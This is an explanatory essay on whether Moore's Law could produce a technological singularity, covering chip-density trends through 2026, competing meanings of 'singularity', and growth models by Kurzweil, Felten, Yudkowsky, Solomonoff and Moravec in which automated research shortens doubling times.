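# Could Moore's Law alone produce a technological singularity, and what would faster-than-exponential progress require?

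## Moore's Law and the meanings of "singularity"

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a roughly steady interval, now given as two years. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, and chipmakers later used it as a planning target. A technological singularity is, loosely, a point at which technological progress becomes so fast or so strange that human history as we know it ends. The two ideas have long been linked. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

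Whether Moore's Law could produce a singularity depends on what each term means. One meaning of "singularity" requires a quantity to become infinite on a specific date. A quantity that doubles on a fixed schedule grows enormous but never becomes infinite. Other meanings of "singularity" require much less.

### What Moore observed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per integrated circuit at which each component is cheapest. An integrated circuit is a set of transistors and other parts made together on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Past a certain number, however, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. The number at which components were cheapest was about 50 in 1965 and had been roughly doubling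 every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, with the cost of a component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. He had little evidence for the trend, having drawn a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The forecast held up anyway. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. Since the first planar transistor of 1959, the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that used less of the surface for wiring and insulation and more for working parts. This last source was nearly exhausted, because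 the newest memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as geometry allowed. Moore thought it could yield another factor of four at most, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures support this fairly well, since larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count about every 1.7 years.

The two-year figure thus began as a forecast of a slowdown. Moore's Law was the combined result of several improvements, not a single process with a fixed speed. Multiplied together, these improvements happened to produce steady exponential growth, and the largest of them ran out within ten years of the original article.

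### Other trends under the same name

Intel's *Press Kit* still defines Moore's Law by the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". People also use the name loosely for chip speed, the falling cost of computation and total computing power. The popular figure of 18 months comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was talking about speed. These quantities have followed very different trends, so an argument that works for one may fail for another.

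Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who has compiled a new database of processors with colleagues at MIT, finds that transistor counts of central processors have fallen below the trend Moore's law predicts. Using data that run to 2025, Koomey (2026) writes in *What's next for computing?* that "Moore's law is definitely slowing". PC Gamer disagrees, citing an Intel desktop chip from 2011 with 1.1 billion transistors and a recent one with just under 18 billion. But that sixteenfold rise took thirteen years, which is one doubling every 3.2 years. At Moore's pace, the newer chip would have had about 100 billion transistors.

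Growth in transistor density, which drove the growth in transistor count for most of its history, has slowed even more. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips under contract, announced in April 2025 that its A14 process would offer a little over 20% more logic density than N2, the process then about to enter production (TSMC, 2025). *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that A14 was still on schedule. TSMC (2026) has also announced A13, a process due in 2029 that saves 6% of the area. At this rate, density would double in about ten years.

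The longer-range plans of imec, a Belgian research centre that publishes a roadmap for the industry, point the same way. In TrendForce's summary of the 2026 edition, the distance from one transistor to the next shrinks to about 45 nanometres in 2028 and then stays at roughly 42 for several generations. (Names such as "0.7 nanometre" are labels for these generations, not measurements of any part of the chip.) One way to keep fitting more transistors on a chip is to stack the two kinds that every logic circuit needs, instead of laying them side by side. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reported in June that stacking would become viable at the 0.7-nanometre generation, which imec expected around 2033. Such roadmaps are statements of intent, and this one had slipped by three years by November. Imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, was then giving 2036 as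 the date for commercial use, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

Chipmakers have partly made up for this by using more silicon. TSMC now joins several chips into packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can print at once, and it plans packages 14 times that area for 2028. A product can therefore keep gaining transistors while the transistors themselves hardly shrink, though the buyer pays for the extra silicon.

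Processor clock speeds levelled off soon after 2000 at a few billion cycles per second, because faster switching produced more heat than a chip could shed. Since then, most performance gains have come from doing more operations in parallel.

The cost of computation has improved much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. The measure weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not by itself raise a chip's score. It relies on the peak performance in manufacturers' specifications, which real workloads seldom reach. The estimate rests on only twelve quarters of data, and progress was uneven. Epoch AI found growth of just 6% a year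 until mid-2024, then a near-doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives the estimate some support, however. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

Total computing power has grown fastest. The combined power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, and the computation used to train the leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold, from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, while the chips' performance per dollar rose only about two and a half times. Spending can grow faster than Moore's Law for some years, but it can't outgrow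 the economy indefinitely. Growth in sales of computing power has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023.

### What people mean by a singularity

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958, in a tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam to his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 and thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman intellect essential, and described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded". In his view, people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. He said he would be surprised if the event came before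 2005 or after 2030. None of this requires any quantity to become infinite. In the slides of a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word by analogy with mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, and "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

A second meaning comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good described this feedback loop but did not specify how fast it would run. Vinge supposed that each generation would take less time to arrive than the last, but he also described how the process might fail to start. If nobody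 managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" for accelerating change in general. He argues that technology evolves, with each stage supplying the tools for the next, and that when one method of computing reaches its limits, another replaces it. The shrinking of transistors is therefore one part of a much longer trend, and in his model the trend's growth rate itself increases.

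In the literal sense, a singularity is a finite date at which the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collects nine senses of the term from the literature and lists this one last. Sandberg writes that "few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory has a collapsing universe reach an infinite state of information at its final moment. The remaining senses on Sandberg's list include a shift to a new form of social organisation and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Another, nearly the opposite of an explosion, is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

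The literal version is worth analysing even though hardly anyone believes it. Sandberg complains that critics take every singularity to be a mathematical one and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some growth economists have even ruled out in advance any equation that gives infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg replies that there is no reason to demand that so abstract a model hold forever. An equation that reaches infinity in some future year may describe growth accurately for decades before then, and break down only near the end, when something it leaves out becomes dominant. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such equations to world population and economic data, read the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. The literal version is also exact enough to test, unlike "a point beyond which prediction fails". Given an equation for how progress speeds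 up further progress, one can work out whether it reaches infinity at a finite date, and then check whether anything in the world follows that equation.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Such equations describe a capability, written *x*, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the computing speed that a dollar buys. Suppose *x* is 100 today and doubles every two years. It reaches 200 after two years, 400 after four and 800 after six. The amount added in each two-year period grows from 100 to 200 to 400, but the proportional increase is always 100%. The growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, and the doubling time is how long *x* takes to double. Both are constant in exponential growth.

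A differential equation states the same thing for each instant:

dx/dt = k·x

The left side is the speed at which *x* is changing now, and the right side is the formula for calculating that speed from the present level. For a doubling time of two years, *k* is about 0.35 per year, so *x* rises at 35 units a year when it is 100 and at 70 when it is 200. Dividing both sides by *x* leaves the growth rate, *k*, which is constant. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *k*. A growth rate of 0.35 increases *x* by 41% over a full year, rather than 35%, because later growth builds on earlier growth.

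The chip trends look like this in the same terms:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth rate *k* (per year) | Increase over a year | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1965 forecast | 1 year | 0.69 | 100% | Moore |
| Components per chip, 1975 forecast | 2 years | 0.35 | 41% | Moore |
| Transistors on a desktop processor since 2011 | 3.2 years | 0.22 | 24% | PC Gamer |
| Logic density, 2025 to 2029 (planned) | about 10 years | 0.07 | 7% | TSMC |
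| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years | 0.40 | 49% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 | 9 months | 0.92 | 150% | Epoch AI |

The choice of *x* can change the shape of the curve as well as its speed. In the 2005 slides, Vinge offered a pessimistic rule, half in jest, to explain how the singularity might fail to happen: the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of the underlying hardware. In the example above, using base-2 logarithms, the software goes from 6.6 to 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6 as the hardware goes from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. The software gains the same amount every two years, so its growth rate falls steadily even though the hardware keeps to Moore's Law.

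## Why a fixed doubling time never gives an infinite rate of progress

A quantity that starts at *x*0 and doubles every *D* years has, after *t* years, the value

x(t) = x0·2^(t/D)

A quantity *x* that doubles every *D* years would have to double infinitely many times to become infinite, which would take forever. By any given date, it has doubled only a finite number of times, so it is still finite.

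The speed of progress is finite too, because in exponential growth it is always a fixed multiple of the level, *x*. The acceleration is a fixed multiple of the speed, and each further rate of change is a fixed multiple of the one before, so none of them can become infinite unless *x* does.

With a two-year doubling time, *x* doubles 50 times in 100 years, which multiplies it by 2^50, or about 10^15. If *x* begins at 100 and is rising by 35 units a year, it ends near 10^17 and is rising by about 4 × 10^16 units a year. The growth rate is still 0.35 per year, and the next doubling will still take two years. Solving the formula for time shows that *x* reaches a level *L* after D·log2(L/x0) years. A millionfold increase takes about 40 years and a billionfold increase about 60. *x* therefore reaches any finite level eventually but never becomes infinite.

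### A curve without a knee

Drawn on ordinary axes, an exponential seems to run flat for a long time and then shoot upwards. Writers on the singularity often call the bend a "knee" and ask whether technology has reached it. But the formula implies that

x(t + s) = 2^(s/D)·x(t)

Moving *s* years along the curve multiplies every value by a constant. Any forty-year stretch would therefore look exactly like any other if the vertical axis were relabeled.

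Where an exponential curve seems to bend depends on where the chart stops. The curve always passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 doublings before it reaches the top. With a two-year doubling time, the last 6.6 years take up nine-tenths of the height, whichever year comes last. Doubling the chart's height moves the bend two years later. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that "exponential patterns do not have knees". On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line.

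An exponential plotted up to the present appears to rise almost vertically now, and would have looked the same at any earlier date. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in his online book The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly draws the sweeping conclusion that the singularity is a phantom, always near and never arriving. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the same property more favorably in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

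Kurzweil, one of Kelly's targets, accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but its effects do not. When the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, an identical step on a logarithmic chart, and it changed the world. Kurzweil added that his metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and never to a point of infinity.

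Kelly's argument shows that an exponential curve has no knee. Some dates on the curve may still matter more than others, because the level keeps rising and some levels may have consequences that lower ones lack. Something other than the curve itself would have to explain why a particular level has those consequences.

### Felten's savings account

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued against a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a January 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. His example of exponential growth is a savings account that pays 1% interest and doubles in about 70 years. In his next post for the center, he pointed out that the owner of such an account will never experience a "wealth explosion".

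Computing power follows the same curve on a shorter timescale. Felten uses the loose version of Moore's Law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months and so improved roughly ten billion times over fifty years. The savings account would need about 2,300 years to grow as much. Felten argues that even at this faster pace, the effects on society arrived gradually, because people do not value computing power for its own sake and have to find ways to turn it into things they do value.

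For a literal singularity, the doubling time would have to shrink to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and he thought that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed that last claim in a comment below the post, arguing that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. Population, for example, once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then by 0.1% and eventually by 1%.

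Felten's second post also starts from a stronger claim than his first one established, treating faster-than-exponential growth as "ruled out" when he had said only that he knew of no grounds for it. His argument settles what happens if the doubling time stays fixed. Whether it will stay fixed is an empirical question, which the savings account example doesn't address.

### Growth rates that rise with the calendar

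For *x* to reach infinity at a finite date, it must grow faster than every exponential. If its growth rate never rose above some ceiling, *x* could never overtake an exponential that grew at the ceiling rate, and that exponential is finite at every date. But Felten noted that super-exponential growth is not enough by itself to produce a singularity, and a simple class of models shows why.

Suppose that the growth rate depends only on the date. Call it *g(t)*:

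(1/x)·dx/dt = g(t)

The left side is the speed at which the logarithm of *x* is changing. Adding up those changes from the start until time *t* gives

ln x(t) = ln x0 + (the area under g from 0 to t)

If the growth rate *g* rises smoothly and is finite at every date, the area under its curve is also finite at every date, and so is *x*, however steeply *g* climbs. The quantity *x* can become infinite only if the modeller chooses a growth rate that itself becomes infinite, such as 1/(T − t), which does so at time *T*.

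The table compares three quantities that all start with a two-year doubling time. One has a constant growth rate. Another has a growth rate that rises by the same amount every year, enough to double over the first decade. The third has a growth rate that doubles every decade.

| | Constant growth rate | Growth rate rising by a fixed amount each year | Growth rate doubling every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
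| Increase after 10 years | 32-fold | 180-fold | 150-fold |
| Increase after 20 years | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold | 3.3 million-fold |
| Increase after 100 years | 10^15 | 10^90 | 10^2,221 |
| Doubling time after 100 years | 2 years | 66 days | 17 hours |

The two rising columns eventually overtake every exponential, but neither reaches infinity in finite time. What more that would take depends on how strongly *x* drives its own growth, which these models leave out.

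### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known forecast of a singularity rests on a growth rate that rises over time. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines since the start of the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart, where a fixed doubling time would have produced a straight line. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote.

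His explanation begins with two quantities: *V*, the computing power that a unit of money buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential. Better computers speed up the growth of knowledge here, but only in proportion to the knowledge that already exists, so the relative growth rate stays at c1·c2.

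To reproduce the upward curve, Kurzweil added *N*, the amount that the world spends on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially for reasons of its own. Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*. Collecting the constants into *c* and writing *k* for the growth rate of spending gives

dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W

Dividing by *W* leaves a growth rate of c·e^(kt), which depends on the date alone. The area under it from 0 to *t* is (c/k)·(e^(kt) − 1), so the solution is

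W(t) = W(0)·exp[(c/k)·(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, meaning that the logarithm of *W*, apart from a constant, grows exponentially. The last column of the table gives this formula's values for *c* = 0.35 and spending that doubles every ten years.

Sandberg's survey of singularity models gives a different solution, in which *W* is proportional to exp(Ct²). This is wrong because the growth rate of exp(Ct²) is 2Ct, which rises linearly, while the equation requires a growth rate that rises exponentially. The error probably goes back to Kurzweil's original essay, which gives the result as (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Under the usual rules for powers, the two exponents multiply, which leaves a constant raised to the power *t*². Kurzweil calls the result a double exponential, and he solved the equation correctly four years later in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the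 appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. (The *W*0 in that solution is the level that *W* approaches in the distant past, not its value at time zero.) The error changes the numbers enormously, as the last two columns of the table suggest, but both curves are finite at every date.

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000, about 11 months in the mid-2020s and 4.3 months in 2100, when $1,000 would buy about 10^58 calculations per second. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been doubling every 1.7 years since 2016. The two measures are not identical, but so far the doubling time has not shortened as the formula requires.

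The assumption about spending is the model's weak point. If spending on computation stopped growing, the growth rate of *W* would stop rising, and the model would return to an ordinary exponential. Sandberg asks why spending should follow a fixed schedule when better technology makes the economy richer and so pays for more computers. If spending grew in proportion to knowledge, the equation would have a finite-time singularity.

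Kurzweil considered explosive equations of that kind in his appendix and rejected them. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and he thought the historical trends fitted a double exponential. He likewise wrote in his 2001 essay that growth rates in the singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Kurzweil and the singularity's Princeton critic thus agree that it will not be a singularity in the literal sense.

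### Crossing a fixed threshold

A quantity that keeps doubling at a steady rate eventually passes any fixed level. The level that has attracted the most attention is the computing power of the human brain. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated this at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. In his appendix, he settled on 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do, and 10^19 for simulating the important details of every neuron.

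Joseph Carlsmith made a more careful estimate in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusts most counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks each neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10%.

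The gap between 10^15 and 10^21 is a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. Kurzweil thought that even large errors in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years. A millionfold error shifts them by about 16 years on his accelerating curve and by 40 years at Moore's steady pace.

The largest machines have already far exceeded Carlsmith's central figure without becoming minds. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 400 times that figure in 2020. LineShine, a newer machine in Shenzhen, has a peak speed of about 2.7 × 10^18 operations per second, 2,700 times the figure.

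*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used LineShine to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the size of a human brain, but the simulation has no memories or skills. Brain scans determined how many neurons went into each small region and how likely the regions were to connect. A random number generator chose the individual connections and their strengths within those limits, and they then stayed fixed. To save memory, the program regenerates each synapse from the same random seed whenever a signal arrives, instead of storing it. This works only because the connections hold nothing the network has learned. The simulation produces plausible patterns of firing and is meant for studying disorders such as epilepsy.

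Processing speed isn't the main obstacle to better brain simulations either. *CerebroSim* sustained only about 1% of its processors' peak speed, because simulating a brain mostly means passing vast numbers of tiny messages between processors. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. They consider the shortage of data an even more fundamental problem. Researchers very rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings of activity from the same brain, and they cannot yet work out what a circuit does from its wiring alone.

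Copying the brain is one way to get the software, but present-day AI systems got theirs through training, which, as Carlsmith explains, turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Cheaper computing therefore helps produce software. But training a system means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing about 5 million games. The hardware needed for training may thus arrive long after the hardware needed to run the finished system. Training also requires suitable data and a method that works, so the date at which a machine matches the brain's speed does not tell us when the software will be ready.

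When the software does exist, crossing a threshold can matter a great deal even though the curve shows nothing unusual there. The simplest illustration in Sandberg's survey, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumes that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. For a long time the machines are so far behind that their progress attracts little notice. Then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability and keep going, which looks sudden to people even though the machines are improving at the same rate as before.

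Computer chess came close to this pattern. In a chart from Felten's second post for Princeton CITP, the ratings of chess programs rise in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, and the line doesn't bend when the programs overtake the best human players. Felten concluded that exponential gains in hardware and algorithms had produced only linear gains in skill. If designing better machines is like playing chess, he argued, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion. But the comparison depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so the programs improved exponentially when measured in odds.

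When one quantity crosses a threshold, the growth rate of another can also change. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the price of machines that can do skilled work falls steadily, much as computer prices do under Moore's Law. While these machines cost more than people, firms buy ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive. Once the machines become cheaper, they start to replace workers, and factories can build them far faster than people can raise and educate children. Over a few years, the economy's growth rate rises at least tenfold, until output doubles within months. Growth stays finite throughout, and the price of computing keeps falling steadily. The transition would be even quicker if the faster economy also sped up technological progress, an effect the model leaves out.

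## What happens when computers do the research behind Moore's Law

If the growth rate of *x* depends only on the date, *x* never becomes infinite. But chips improve because engineers design each new generation, and the two-year doubling time is how long that takes at human speed. If computers did this work, each generation of chips would speed up the design of the next. The same rule that gives ordinary exponential growth when people do the work would then, in theory, give infinite speed within a few years.

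### Two years, one year, six months

The best-known statement of the argument is *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay published on the web (Yudkowsky, 1996). It starts from the familiar version of Moore's Law, in which computing speed doubles every two years. It then restates the law as a doubling every two years of work, and finally as a doubling "every two subjective years of work", where subjective time is time as the researchers experience it. These versions are equivalent for human researchers, who do one year of work per calendar year. They differ for a researcher running as software, because doubling the computer's speed lets that researcher do two years of work in one calendar year.

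Suppose, then, that AI systems reach the level of human researchers and take over from them. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. They move to the new machines and need only one calendar year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Each term is half the time left before the four-year mark, so the sum approaches 4 and never passes it. After *n* doublings, the machines are 2^n times as fast as at the start, and 4/2^n years remain. For most of the period, progress looks fast but ordinary. After three and a half years, computers are eight times as fast, compared with 3.4 times under the usual Moore's Law. They are about 1,000 times as fast after ten doublings, with 34 hours left, and about a million times as fast after twenty, with two minutes left.

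If the argument is valid, Moore's Law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The breakdown would be an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines become more intelligent, not just faster. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers also considers them together. If a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent appears every two subjective years, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

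In this combined version, however, ten generations make the machines 1,000 times faster but only 2.6 times more intelligent. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, and the machines would have to design and build the last of these in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers doesn't expect the process to run that far, since physics limits it. He argues only that speed and intelligence might far exceed the human level before it stopped.

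Chalmers notes that the essay forecast a singularity by 2021, that its web page was later labeled "obsolete", and that in his later work Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends.

### Upgrading without waiting

In Yudkowsky's version, the researchers keep using their old machines until computing speed has doubled. They would finish sooner if they switched to better chips as soon as those became available.

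Let *x* be computing speed, set to 1 at the moment when the machines match human researchers. At speed *x*, they do *x* years of work in each calendar year. Every year of work raises the logarithm of *x* by ln 2/2, which is just Moore's Law with a two-year doubling time. The growth rate per calendar year is therefore

(1/x)·dx/dt = (ln 2/2)·x

and multiplying both sides by *x* gives

dx/dt = (ln 2/2)·x²

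The only difference from exponential growth is the extra factor of *x*. Dividing by x² and integrating from the start gives 1 − 1/x = (ln 2/2)·t, so

x(t) = 1/(1 − (ln 2/2)·t)

The denominator falls linearly and reaches zero after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. This is hyperbolic growth, in which *x* varies inversely with the time left before a fixed date. The first doubling takes 1.44 years, the next 0.72 and the one after that 0.36. Each doubling still takes half as long as the last, but the total is 2.9 years instead of 4 because the researchers no longer spend each round on outdated machines. In that time, human researchers would have made computers 2.7 times as fast.

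### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay, Ray Solomonoff, who worked on mechanizing inductive inference, published a model with the same kind of ending. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes a series of milestones, including a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training that machine would be very expensive, but the next one would cost little to train because the first machine's memory could be copied. People could therefore buy artificial computer scientists in bulk, at a price that kept falling.

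The model has two moving quantities. *C* is the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Here *x* is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. Spending on artificial researchers is a constant *R*, so the community grows at the rate of spending times what each dollar buys:

C' = R·x

(The dash means rate of change.) The growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community working on it:

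(log x)' = A·C

Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, which is slower than most versions of Moore's Law. If the community stays at its human size, *C* = 1, this requires *A* = ln 2/4, or about 0.173. When machines have doubled the community, the cost halves in two years.

To combine the equations, write the second as x' = A·C·x. Since *x* = C'/R by the first equation, x' = (A/R)·C·C'. The product C·C' is the rate at which C²/2 changes, so *x* must rise in step with (A/2R)·C². Both *x* and *C* start at 1, which fixes the constant:

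x = 1 + (A/2R)·(C² − 1)

Putting this back into the first equation leaves one equation for the size of the community:

C' = R + (A/2)·(C² − 1)

If *R* is zero, *C* stays at 1 and computing follows its old exponential. With any positive *R*, *C* grows until the squared term dominates and then becomes infinite at a finite date. Unlike Kurzweil's model, this one needs only a flat budget, because the same money buys more researchers each year as prices fall, and the extra researchers make prices fall faster.

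The date follows from an exact solution. Let *b* be the square root of 2R/A − 1. Then the time to infinity is

T = (2/(A·b))·arctan(b)

For *R* below A/2, the number under the root is negative. The formula then uses the square root of 1 − 2R/A and the hyperbolic arctangent. Solomonoff's own figures, which Sandberg repeats in his survey, are slightly too high:

| Spending *R* | Years to infinity, as published | Years to infinity, exact solution |
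|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The errors are all about a tenth of a year, which suggests that Solomonoff integrated the equation numerically using slightly too large steps. They make no substantive difference.

With *R* = 1, one year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. With *R* = 0.01, buying them would take a century of spending at those prices, but the singularity comes only 17 years later than with *R* = 1. This is because a community with less money can wait for prices to fall. At small budgets, each further tenfold cut delays the singularity by at most about 13 years, the time the price of computing takes to fall tenfold at the old rate.

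Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines, costing $100 billion, would match the world's computer scientists. Forty years of halving would bring that price down to about $100 million by 2025, so a budget of $10 million a year would give *R* = 0.1. The model would then start in 2025 and reach a singularity in 2036. Sandberg points out that it starts only if machines of near-human ability exist by then.

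"Infinity is a bit high", Solomonoff conceded. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. That forecast relies on the equations at the stage where he expected them to fail. In his equations, the community has not quite doubled after five years and is about 12 times as large after ten. It reaches 100 times its original size only six weeks before the end. In roughly the eleven months before it reaches that size, the price of computing has to fall 75-fold.

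He said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. They had continued to fall only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, and Hutter calls the argument "Solomonoff's law". But no single researcher gets faster in these equations. The machines get cheaper and so more numerous, and in the model a hundred researchers count as one researcher working a hundred times as fast. In a set of afterthoughts, Solomonoff suggested that a large machine would do better than this, since its parts could share ideas in full detail while human scientists have to talk. His model doesn't account for the opposite possibility, that a crowd of researchers gets less done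 than its size suggests.

### People and computers together

Both arguments begin with machines that already match human researchers. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also considered a gradual handover. He let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for the speed of computers, and assumed that each added piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

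V = exp(W)

If a fixed number of people work without help from computers, knowledge grows at a constant rate. In units chosen to avoid constants, dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), which is Moore's Law.

If computers do all the work, knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to their speed (V). Then dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and zero when it occurs. Yudkowsky's argument gives the same hyperbola when the researchers upgrade continuously.

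Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. The contributions add up, so dW/dt = 1 + V, and

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Long before the end, exp(−t) is much larger than 1, so *V* almost equals exp(t). Near the end, *V* is approximately −1/t. The table converts the results back to ordinary units, assuming that people alone would double computing speed every two years.

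| Time left | Computers' contribution compared with people's | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 1% | 1.98 years |
| 7 years | 10% | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | equal | 1 year |
| 3.3 months | 10 times | 2.2 months |
| 10 days | 100 times | 1 week |

Computers catch up with people exactly one ordinary doubling time before the singularity. Seven years before it, the doubling time has shortened by only a tenth, which would be hard to detect in the uneven data on chips. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore doesn't refute the model, but it isn't evidence for it either, because a world without any feedback would have produced the same record.

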